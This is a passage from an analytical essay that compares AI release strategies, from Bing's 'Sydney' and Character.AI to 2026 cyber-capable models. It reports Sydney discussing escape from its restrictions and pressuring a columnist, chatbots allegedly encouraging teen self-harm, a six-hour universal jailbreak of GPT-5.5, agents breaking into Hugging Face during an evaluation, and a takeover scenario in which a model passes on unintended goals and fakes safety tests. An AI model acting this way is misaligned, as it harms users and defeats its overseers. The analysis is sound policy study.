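The contrast between ChatGPT and the API lends some support to the adaptation prediction. Similar models had been available to developers for months, but few people outside the industry had paid attention. Institutions began to respond only when anyone could use one for free in a chat window. A release that only specialists notice won't do much to help society get used to AI.

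ChatGPT suddenly introduced the public to a technology that had been improving gradually. Many schools banned it almost at once because they feared cheating. New York City's public schools blocked it in January 2023 and lifted the ban in May, which is fast for a large school system. The reversal suggests that officials had learned something about how to handle the product, but it doesn't show that they were any better prepared for the next one.

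People have adjusted less well to ChatGPT's false answers. OpenAI warned about them on the first day, but two years later people were citing material ChatGPT had made up in court filings. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said that early users had known to check its answers, but that the vast majority of people aren't engineers and shouldn't have to check. As a product spreads, it reaches people who know less about its faults, so the average user can become less prepared even as early users gain experience.

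Responses to the slower harms took longer still. A newspaper investigation prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which explained sycophancy to policymakers and came out three months after OpenAI withdrew the April update. OpenAI announced plans for parental controls in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's public release.

Meanwhile, the launch was changing what institutions had to adjust to by alarming Google and setting off a rush of investment. In March 2023, three months after ChatGPT came out, Agarwal said the stakes were already much higher than six months earlier, though still lower than they might be in another year. Gradual release is supposed to let people practise while the stakes are low, and by her account that period was already getting shorter.

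## What happens when the model or the team is the same?

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had different staff, models and customers as well as different release dates, so any of these could explain a difference in their results. Three other comparisons each remove at least one of these confounds. Microsoft and OpenAI launched versions of the same model five weeks apart. Two researchers left Google after it refused to launch their chatbot, and released one at their own company. In 2022, three developers had image generators of roughly similar quality and gave the public very different kinds of access. None of these is a natural experiment, because the companies still chose their own release strategies.

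### GPT-4 in Bing and in ChatGPT

Microsoft opened a preview of its new Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, with a chatbot that soon became known by its old code name, Sydney. On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4, the more capable successor to the model behind ChatGPT. Microsoft confirmed the same day that users of the Bing preview had already been using an early version of GPT-4, GeekWire reported. The public could therefore use an early GPT-4 through Microsoft for five weeks while OpenAI was still working on its own version. When it released GPT-4, OpenAI said it had spent six months making the model safer, partly with lessons from ChatGPT.

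Bing's chatbot argued with users, discussed ways to escape its restrictions and tried to persuade a New York Times columnist to leave his marriage, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. HotHardware's *Microsoft Sydney AI Chatbot Offers Alarming, Dark Reply* adds that it said it wanted to steal nuclear codes. About ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited people to five chat turns per session and fifty per day. Less than a week later, it began bringing the chatbot to its phone apps (Associated Press, 2023). By 16 March, the waiting list had almost disappeared, according to *Microsoft opens its Bing chatbot to basically everyone* (Morris, 2023).

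Nothing similar became notorious when OpenAI put GPT-4 into ChatGPT. The two products shared a model and came out in the same season, but they differed in other ways that could easily explain the contrast, so OpenAI's extra five weeks of work may not be the reason.

Microsoft said it had customised GPT-4 for search, according to Virtualization Review's *GPT-4, Powering New Bing, 'Surpasses ChatGPT in Its Advanced Reasoning Capabilities'* (2023). Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft* describes Prometheus, a Microsoft system that combined GPT and Bing to answer with current information. A hostile reply could therefore have come from the early version of GPT-4, from Microsoft's changes to it, or from the web pages it was given. ChatGPT's version of GPT-4 couldn't search the web at launch.

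OpenAI also launched GPT-4 in easier conditions. It offered the model first to paying subscribers, in a chat product that the public had been using for more than three months, and it had been able to watch Bing fail. If OpenAI changed anything in response, Microsoft's early launch helped make OpenAI's later launch look good.

### The complaint from India

The record of an earlier trial is more informative than the contrast between the two launches. On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India complained on a Microsoft forum about a rude new chat mode in Bing. *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) quotes one of its replies, "I do not need or want your feedback." Another reply called a user "irrelevant and doomed", according to *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023).

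The complaint came eleven weeks before the February launch, so a limited trial was enough to reveal this kind of hostility. This counts against the claim that a developer must release a system generally to find such faults, although it supports letting some outsiders use it. Microsoft seems to have taken the problem seriously. The Star (2023) reported that the company had spent months tuning its chatbot models to fix aggressive replies dating back to November. Microsoft launched the preview before that work had succeeded.

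Microsoft's explanation complicates this account. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Admits to Testing Deranged Bing AI Long Before Officially Launching It* quotes a statement in which the company said Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature based on earlier models, which it had begun testing more than a year before. The user in India may not, then, have been talking to GPT-4. Microsoft had an interest in making the early complaints seem less relevant, but the statement is plausible because a company can change the model behind a product without changing much else.

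If Microsoft is right, the comparison with OpenAI is weaker. Two different models behaved badly in Bing, and one of them caused much less trouble in ChatGPT, so the fault may have come mainly from how Microsoft built its product. In that case OpenAI could perhaps have launched GPT-4 in February without the hostility, and its extra five weeks may have made little difference. To test this, someone would have to run the same version of GPT-4 in both products and compare their replies to the same long conversations. Neither company has published such a test.

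The Wall Street Journal reported that early in 2023 OpenAI advised Microsoft to slow down and warned it about launching the new Bing without further training. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* describes the companies' relationship as mutually beneficial but sometimes contentious, so the people who told the Journal about the warning may have wanted to shift blame. Still, if the report is accurate, OpenAI thought this release was too early, even though it is the company best known for defending early release.

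Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, defended the timing by telling Wired that Microsoft hadn't launched the chatbot on the first day he saw it because the company had to build a "safety harness". According to an article that HKCERT reposted, he also suggested that laboratory tests couldn't cover everything that came up in real use. That is a fair argument for outside testing but a weak defence of the February launch, because outsiders in India had already reported similar behaviour.

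General release seems to have made Microsoft act faster. Months of tuning after the first complaints had not solved the problem, but the company limited conversations about ten days after the preview opened. As with ChatGPT, publicity seems to have made a known problem more urgent. The limit was simple enough that Microsoft could have imposed it before the launch.

Shorter conversations made users less likely to reach the point where the model's behaviour deteriorated, but they did not fix the model. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations. The two problems may have different causes, but the whole industry had had reason to test long conversations since Bing's very public problems more than two years earlier. This is evidence against a strong form of the correction prediction, in which a lesson learned from one product reliably protects users of the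 next.

### The LaMDA researchers at Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built a chatbot at Google, but the company refused to launch it because of concerns about safety and its reputation, so they launched one at Character.AI in September 2022. Users could talk to imitations of real or fictional people, such as Queen Elizabeth and Draco Malfoy, or design their own companions (Fortune, 2024).

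Character.AI released its chatbot more than two months before ChatGPT came out, so it wasn't hurrying to answer ChatGPT's success the way Google was with Bard. The leading researchers were also the same in both cases. They had wanted to release a chatbot at Google and released one soon after leaving, which suggests that the employer's position made much of the difference. Shazeer gave a similar explanation to Business Insider (2023).

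An average Google team might not have behaved the same way at a startup. Shazeer and De Freitas left partly because they were unusually keen to launch, and they hired people with similar preferences. In a September 2023 interview, published as *Universally Accessible Intelligence*, Shazeer described his staff as people who love inventing things and launching them.

In the same interview, Shazeer said the founders had decided to form a startup and "maximally accelerate". He wanted to push the technology ahead immediately instead of waiting five years for someone to solve all its problems. He thought this was acceptable for an artificial friend, because it was entertainment and making things up was part of its appeal. An artificial doctor would need great care, he said, because false information could hurt someone.

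That reasoning covers LaMDA's tendency to make false claims, the fault Google had measured most carefully. It leaves out the risk that a person might become too attached to a character or take its advice seriously. There were already signs of how much the product could matter to people. Shazeer's interviewer, Sarah Wang, put average use at two hours a day, and Shazeer spoke of billions of lonely people as an unmet need. While he still ran the company, he also recalled a user who had turned a video game character into a therapist, which the company had not expected.

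So release did reveal something the developers hadn't planned for, and they responded by leaving users more or less free to choose. Harrison Dupré, in *OpenAI Just Hired a Guy Accused of Terrible Things*, quotes Shazeer from December 2023: "get something out there and let users decide what they think it's good for". This resembles how developers learn from use in iterative deployment, but it leaves out the developer's deciding that some uses need safeguards.

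### Deaths, lawsuits and limits on minors

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in early 2024 after months of talking to Character.AI's chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that an inappropriate relationship with a chatbot had led her son to withdraw from his family, and that the company lacked proper safeguards and failed to respond adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm. The Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026) reports that, according to the lawsuit, he felt he had fallen in love with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from "Game of Thrones". Google has said that Character.AI was a separate company and that Google had no role in designing or managing its model.

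No court has decided whether the chatbot contributed to his death. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue, including claims against Google, but dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, according to Legal Newsline. She also wrote that she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech "at this stage", as the Free Speech Center reports. At that point in a case, a judge decides only whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true.

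The parties agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports that the terms weren't immediately available. A settlement is not an admission of the allegations, and it means no trial will establish what the company knew and when.

The number of deaths alone doesn't show whether the chatbots contributed to them. Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026) describes a court filing by a group of states. According to the filing, the platform had more than 2.1 million American accounts whose owners gave an age under 18, out of about 21 million. Suppose these accounts belonged to 2.1 million different teenagers, and that 5 in every 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year. About 105 of them would die by suicide each year even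 if the chatbots had no effect. The chatbots could still have contributed to particular deaths or raised the overall rate, but finding out would take detailed records of individual cases or a comparison with similar teenagers who didn't use the product.

In October 2025, Character.AI announced its strongest restriction, which would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats by 25 November, and said it would introduce a system for checking ages (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Australia's eSafety Commissioner also lists a teen version with a two-hour daily limit. The ban took effect more than three years after the public launch and about 13 months after Garcia sued. The company had introduced other safeguards by then, but it took much longer to stop these conversations than Microsoft took to shorten Bing's.

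One obvious reason for the difference is that a journalist could publish one of Bing's hostile replies and anyone could see the problem. A teenager's attachment to a character builds up slowly and in private, like the slower harms from ChatGPT, and looks like success in daily usage figures. The restriction also had a direct commercial cost, while shortening conversations with a search engine did much less harm to Microsoft's business.

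In a newly unredacted complaint, Kentucky also alleges that chatbots encouraged users to starve or harm themselves in conversations from 2025, according to *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026). If the allegations are accurate, serious failures continued after the company had learned of similar ones from the first lawsuit. Oberoi couldn't reproduce the behaviour in October 2026, but the company had added safeguards by then, so his test is weak evidence about the product in 2025.

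Character.AI filed for bankruptcy that month. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company also blamed high development costs, and CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The bankruptcy is poor evidence about whether the founders released their chatbot too early, because an expensive product can bankrupt a careful company too.

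The sale bears more directly on what a developer learns from users. In December 2026 the company selected a buyer for its platform, and a Delaware court was due to consider the sale. The company said the buyer wouldn't receive accounts or data from users under 18. Several states objected to the transfer of other private chats, some of which mentioned self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Such conversations could help a developer understand a harm, but transferring them to a company that users never chose to trust can cause further harm.

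Even this comparison doesn't show what would have happened if Google had released LaMDA. When the researchers left Google, they also changed the product, from a general conversational system to characters that people could befriend, and this attracted a young audience. Google might have released a duller chatbot to adults, and fewer of them might have become attached to it. Google might also have reached far more people through its voice assistant. Character.AI's record is therefore weak evidence about the effect of launching LaMDA earlier, though it is good evidence that a small company can launch what a large one won't, and that a developer may respond slowly even after learning about an unexpected use.

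The researchers' later careers make it even harder to treat the companies as independent. Google brought both men back in August 2024 in a deal that Harrison Dupré puts at $2.7 billion. Shazeer became a co-lead of Google's Gemini models, then announced in 2026 that he was moving to OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*. Whatever he learned from Character.AI's users could influence release decisions at both companies.

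### Three image generators in 2022

In 2022 the developers of three systems that turn written descriptions into pictures made sharply different decisions within a few months of each other.

| System | First public announcement | Access in 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DALL-E 2, from OpenAI | 6 April | Selected users at first; invitations for a million people on the waiting list from 20 July; open sign-up from 28 September |
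| Imagen, from Google | May | Research paper only at first, with no code or public demo |
| Stable Diffusion, from Stability AI and partners | August | Weights available for anyone to download from 22 August |

Anyone who has a model's weights, the main part of its parameters, can run the model without its developer, given a suitable computer and ordinary software. OpenAI kept the weights of DALL-E 2 on its own machines, as it had with GPT-3, so it could block requests and change the system for everyone at once.

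DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion are a closer match than LaMDA and ChatGPT because they had broadly similar abilities and were released or withheld in the same year, but their developers took different precautions. OpenAI had removed explicit sexual and violent images from DALL-E 2's training data. Google said it was withholding Imagen because people could misuse it and because some of its training data came from uncurated web images that included pornography and harmful stereotypes. Stable Diffusion came with a filter for explicit pictures, but users could switch it off.

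DALL-E 2 had more than 1.5 million users when OpenAI ended the waiting list. OpenAI said that learning from real use had helped it make its filters better at rejecting sexual and violent requests. This example favours iterative deployment because access grew in steps and OpenAI could apply each lesson to the system people were already using. Google avoided public misuse of Imagen over the same months, but it learned little about what the public would try to do with it.

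Stable Diffusion had much worse consequences in at least one area, child sexual abuse imagery. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to find and remove such imagery, reported that its analysts had found 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark web forum in a single month. They assessed the 11,108 most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. Offenders on the forum discussed Stable Diffusion in particular, and some had trained models further on pictures of real victims.

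More recent figures suggest that the problem has grown and spread to video. The foundation counted 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. These videos can't all be attributed to one developer, and certainly not to a decision about a still-image generator in 2022. Video models improved a great deal over the same period, and the count also depends on where analysts look. But the increase is so large that better searching probably doesn't explain most of it.

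As with GPT-2 and GPT-3, the counts also depend on who can monitor use. A company that hosts a model can report illegal requests, but when people run a model at home, analysts see only what those people later share. If a hosted service reported 500 illegal requests and analysts found 50 illegal pictures from a downloaded model, that would not show that the hosted service was ten times as dangerous.

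Hosted models can also produce this material on a large scale. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, generated about 3 million sexualised images over 11 days around the start of 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Keeping the weights private didn't make Grok safe, but it let xAI restrict the feature for everyone within weeks, after pressure from the public and regulators.

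### Why a developer can't recall published weights

Stability AI had no equivalent way to restrict Stable Diffusion. The weights were a file of a few gigabytes that people could copy in minutes and run on a good home computer. The company could improve its next version, but it couldn't make anyone delete the old one or install a fix.

In November 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2, after filtering explicit images out of the training data. Many users complained that it was worse at drawing people and kept using earlier versions. In August 2024 Runway, one of the companies behind Stable Diffusion, removed version 1.5 from a popular site for sharing models, but other people had already copied it and kept sharing it. By contrast, when OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025, it restored the previous version for hundreds of millions of people in about a day.

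Published weights do have safety benefits. Outsiders can examine a model without its developer's permission and repeat each other's tests on the same version. Openness about training data also helped. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found more than 3,200 suspected links to child sexual abuse imagery in LAION-5B, the public dataset from which Stable Diffusion's training images came. Nobody outside OpenAI could have searched DALL-E 2's training data this way.

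It is also unclear how soon a similar model would have become available if Stability AI had kept its weights private. Other groups could have trained one on the same public collection of images, much as several researchers copied GPT-2 in 2019. Nobody has measured the harm attributable to the release, which is the extra abuse that occurred because a capable model was available sooner, and perhaps because it was better or easier to adapt than its replacement would have been.

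The case for releasing in steps nevertheless applies poorly to published weights. It depends on the developer seeing how people use a system and being able to correct it, and publishing the weights largely prevents both. Publication also can't be reversed. OpenAI could have published the weights of DALL-E 2 after watching people use it for a year, but Stability AI couldn't withdraw those of Stable Diffusion after learning the same lessons.

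## What did the split over cyber-capable models in 2026 show?

In April 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI made opposite decisions about releasing models that were unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a few dozen organisations, while OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the general public by the end of the month. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, at first found the two about equally capable, so they looked like a much closer match than LaMDA and ChatGPT. Later tests showed that they were less closely matched. In June the US government also delayed two releases, which is closer to the outside event that a natural experiment needs.

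### Who could use each model

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and offered it to more than 40 organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Most of them build or maintain software that much of the internet depends on. In a programme called Project Glasswing, they would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own code before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic's Logan Graham expected other companies to release models with similar capabilities in six to 18 months.

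OpenAI matched Mythos, the model Anthropic was withholding, in less than one month, at least on the first test results. Willison (2026) pointed out on 30 April that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos and that anyone could already use it. But Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* describes a public version with stricter safeguards and a more permissive one, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for vetted people who protect critical infrastructure. Even they couldn't use it to steal credentials or write malware.

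Both companies therefore restricted access to their most dangerous capabilities, but OpenAI also offered the public a safeguarded version, while Anthropic had no public version of Mythos until June. This comparison is narrower than one between releasing a model and withholding it, and it mostly tests whether safeguards can make general access safe.

### How alike were the models?

The AI Security Institute tested both models on isolated security puzzles and on a simulated attack called The Last Ones, in which a model has to complete 32 steps to take over a small corporate network. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos was the first model to finish the attack and that it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

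The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives the first comparison with GPT-5.5. The institute later ran more attempts with a newer checkpoint of Mythos, meaning a version saved at a later point in its development, and published them in AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
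| Expert-level puzzles | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| The Last Ones, first comparison | 3 of 10 attempts | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, later runs | 6 of 10 (newer checkpoint) | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, an attack on an industrial control system | 3 of 10 (newer checkpoint) | None |

The difference on the puzzles was within the margin of error. The institute also initially reported 73% for Mythos, and that figure later changed by more than the gap between the two models.

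Ten attempts per model are far too few to tell the models apart on the simulated attack. If both had a true success rate of 25%, their scores over ten attempts each would still differ about four times in five. Testers would need nearly 300 attempts with each model to distinguish a true success rate of 30% from one of 20%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

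A sample this small can also hide a large difference. A model that succeeds half the time would fail to beat one that succeeds a fifth of the time in about one in nine comparisons. So the score of three against two wasn't good evidence that the models were equal, although many people read it that way. The later score of six against three isn't conclusive either, because two models that both succeed 45% of the time would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time.

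Better evidence came in June, when Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The analysis combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit development, the skill of turning a known flaw into a working attack. It explained that some early comparisons had used a weaker checkpoint of Mythos than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and that several tests were too easy to separate the best models. On harder tests, the partners' version was clearly ahead of GPT-5.5. Epoch AI estimated that the partners' version was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of three to 13 months), and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months).

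These intervals overlap, and Anthropic had supported the development of ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two of the tests on which Mythos made its largest gains. But the institute's later runs also suggest that Mythos is more capable, and of the two models, only Mythos has finished Cooling Tower. Most likely, Anthropic restricted a somewhat more dangerous model than the one OpenAI released. If so, a smooth launch for GPT-5.5 is weaker evidence that Anthropic could have launched Mythos safely.

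### Why the same capability can reach users differently

These tests measure what a model can do when a skilled tester directs it, and ordinary users may get much less from the same model. Suppose two companies have identical models that complete a certain attack in 30 of 100 attempts. One company gives its model to 50 vetted organisations. The other gives its model to everyone, but with a filter that stops 98 of every 100 attempts. An ordinary user of the public model would succeed in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts, while someone who knew how to evade the filter would still succeed in 30. The risk from general release therefore depends heavily on how hard the filter is to evade.

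According to The Decoder, the institute's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a way of evading its filter that worked on every type of malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them to try. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't confirm that the final version worked because of a configuration problem. Six hours of expert effort is a real obstacle for a casual criminal but hardly one for a well-organised group, which can also share any method it finds.

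The Decoder suggested that Anthropic could perhaps have skipped its extra caution, or that a shortage of computing power explains the slow rollout of Mythos better than safety does. The test results don't support the first suggestion, because they cover neither the safeguards Anthropic would have used nor the harm that followed either release. If the second is true, the slow rollout is weak evidence of how cautious Anthropic was, because a company without enough chips would restrict access however safe it thought the model was.

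### What defenders found and fixed

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May in *Project Glasswing* (2026), which reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software in roughly the first month. The browser maker Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

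Anthropic also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed 1,587 as real, but only 1,094 as high or critical. By then, Anthropic had reported about 530 high or critical flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

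By September the number of findings had grown, but the bottleneck remained. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings, of which Anthropic's public ledger marked 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard gave 421, and Garrity couldn't reconcile the two. Among the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but anyone can check his figures against the ledger.

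The security expert Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, had raised a similar doubt in the spring. He found it odd that maintainers had fixed so few of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic wouldn't release details. Anthropic has a reasonable answer to the second complaint, which is that researchers conventionally wait 90 days before publishing a flaw so that users can update their software before attackers can use it. But the wait meant that outsiders had to take much of the early evidence on trust. Schneier also denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, but that remains an open question.

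Epoch AI explains why it is still unclear how much better Mythos is than earlier models at finding software flaws. Serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. Mythos found a single minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already scanned. Epoch AI knew of no test that could still distinguish the best models by their ability to find flaws in source code.

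Access to the best model may not have been the main constraint on fixing flaws. Anthropic reported that in three weeks, business customers fixed more than 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. They worked faster than the open-source maintainers largely because they were repairing their own code. A defender with staff and a public model may fix more flaws than a volunteer who receives a list of them from a restricted model.

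OpenAI had its own defender programmes, Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* reports that OpenAI expanded them in June to organisations in Australia, Canada, Japan and several European countries, among others. A count of flaws from these programmes would be hard to compare with Anthropic's, because the two companies chose different partners, who searched different code with different budgets. A fair test would run both models on the same unscanned code with the same budget, then have the same maintainers judge the findings.

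### What is known about misuse

Restricting a model doesn't guarantee that only approved people use it, because an access list can fail just as a filter can. A caption in Kutuzov's *Particularly dangerous* cites a Bloomberg report that unauthorised users gained access to Mythos. This is thin evidence, and it doesn't establish what those users did.

Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5's launch had not led to a cyber catastrophe. That is evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but much weaker evidence that the release caused no extra crime. A criminal who uses a chatbot to break into a small business has no reason to say so, and the victim may not discover the break-in for months.

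Even full records from both companies would be hard to compare. Anthropic's partners were established organisations with lawyers and reputations, so researchers would expect very little misuse from them whatever the model could do. OpenAI had a far larger and more varied group of users. Anthropic would therefore almost certainly record less misuse, and the difference would be very weak evidence about the value of its decision. A more useful measure would be the number of successful attacks that attackers carried out with GPT-5.5 and couldn't have carried out with an older model, but investigators would need to know which tools the attackers used and how they would have managed without them.

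### When the government decided

Anthropic wrote in its May report that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a general release of models like Mythos. Eighteen days later, on 9 June, it launched Claude Fable 5, a public version with stronger filters, along with Mythos 5 for approved users.

Within days the US government banned foreign nationals from using either model. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company suspended access for everyone. Officials feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and by 1 July Anthropic had restored access to Fable worldwide.

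OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was also delayed, though less dramatically. The Information reported in late June that Altman had told staff it would go first to a small group of partners. OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July.

These delays are more promising as natural experiments than any earlier case because neither company fully controlled them. A government order looks like the outside event that Titiunik's definition requires, but it is only useful for comparison if the model's apparent danger didn't prompt it. Officials cited the risk of jailbreaks, so the order may not meet that condition.

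Axios mentions reports that personality clashes between Anthropic and the Trump administration played a part in the order. During the suspension, OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber without any such trouble, although it scored 85.6% on a test called CyberGym and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. If personality clashes did lead to the order, it would be more useful to researchers, because a personal quarrel has little to do with how often a model helps criminals. The order could then serve as something close to random assignment.

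But the quarrel was only partly personal. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The caution behind that refusal may also influence how Anthropic builds its safeguards. If so, the confound that the political explanation seemed to remove is still there. The CyberGym scores don't settle much either, because Epoch AI thinks the test can barely distinguish the best models anymore.

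The suspension was also too short to measure an effect on serious misuse. If Fable would have contributed to an average of one serious attack a month while available, there would still have been about a 55% chance of seeing none in 18 days. Anyone who wanted help with an attack could also have switched to another model, so the number of attacks during the suspension wouldn't show whether it had worked. The delay of GPT-5.6 has the same weaknesses.

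During the suspension, Anthropic agreed to give the government early access to future models for testing, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity. Comparing Fable in early June with Fable in July would therefore mix the effect of the pause with the effect of whatever the company did differently afterwards.

Future holds could provide better evidence if governments made them by a published rule. If officials delayed every model that scored above 80 on a test of hacking ability, researchers could compare a model that scored 81 with one that scored 79. The two would be about equally dangerous, but only one would be delayed. Investors and executives quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) wanted clear rules because case-by-case decisions made business planning hard. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI startup, warned that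 developers might game such tests. That would also spoil the comparison, because the companies just below the line would be the ones that had worked hardest to get there. And with only a handful of leading developers, few models would score close to the line.

### Should a developer hold back a model it uses itself?

Both the voluntary and the compulsory delays applied mainly to outsiders. Anthropic's staff began using a first version of Mythos on 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. Eli Lifland, an AI forecaster, argues in AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* that using a model internally while delaying its public release may be worse than releasing it.

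He mainly worries about an AI taking control from humanity, or helping a small group do so. In his simplified account, a company first uses a model internally to help build a more capable one. If the first model has goals its developers didn't intend, it can pass them on to its successor. This happens before the company tests the successor for public release, so delaying that release comes too late to remove the main danger. The successor might also be able to appear safe in the tests, or competition might push the company to release it anyway.

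On this view, delay also widens the gap between the models a developer has and the ones everyone else knows about, so the public and most officials are reacting to models that are months out of date. It concentrates the benefits in one company and keeps outside researchers from studying the strongest systems. Lifland doubts that restricted release solves this, because a few dozen partners can't create the broad awareness that a public launch does. He tentatively concludes that developers shouldn't delay public release unless they also slow down development and internal use, and that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

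He takes several objections to early release seriously. Early release helps criminals and perhaps terrorists, and he accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. Early release also lets rival developers use the new model to speed up their own research or train their models on its answers, which he considers plausibly the largest drawback. People who get used to delaying public releases may also find it easier to agree on delaying internal ones later.

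His point about where the danger arises is the strongest part of the argument, and it doesn't depend on a forecast about superintelligence. A model that a company's staff use for practical work can cause harm before outsiders have access. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Delaying a launch doesn't prevent that kind of harm. The claim that a public launch would help society respond is much less certain. ChatGPT made people aware of AI, but it also set off the race that Lifland worries about.

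The case for delay is strongest in cyber security, where time can favour defenders. Defenders have to confirm each flaw, write a fix and get users to install it, which can take months, while an attacker needs to find only one usable flaw. If both get a powerful new tool on the same day, the attacker can act first. Anthropic argues that giving a head start to the organisations that maintain essential software helps correct this imbalance, and Mozilla's 271 fixes are an example.

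The value of a head start depends on how much defenders can do with it. Anthropic reported that serious open-source flaws found by Mythos took two weeks to fix on average, but people first had to confirm and report them, and on 22 May the company still had 827 confirmed serious flaws waiting to be disclosed. Anthropic launched Fable 5 nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, less than the conventional 90 days for disclosing a single flaw. The restriction therefore probably helped well-staffed partners a good deal and volunteer projects less. Paying more people to check and fix code during those weeks might have made the same delay more useful.

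Lifland's argument and Anthropic's are partly compatible because they concern different dangers. A short delay in release can reduce hacking by outsiders, but it does nothing about a model that misbehaves inside the company. The arguments conflict when the delay grows long, or when the developer uses the extra months to build an even stronger model that nobody outside the company can examine.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff made heavy use of an unreleased system called Model 2, which was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. Anthropic disclosed this in August and said it had no plans to release the model. It described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions it routinely trains, and said the improvement was smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. The case shows that a gap between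 internal and public models can open without anyone deciding to delay a release for safety, and that a rule about public releases wouldn't affect such a gap.

### How the strategies converged

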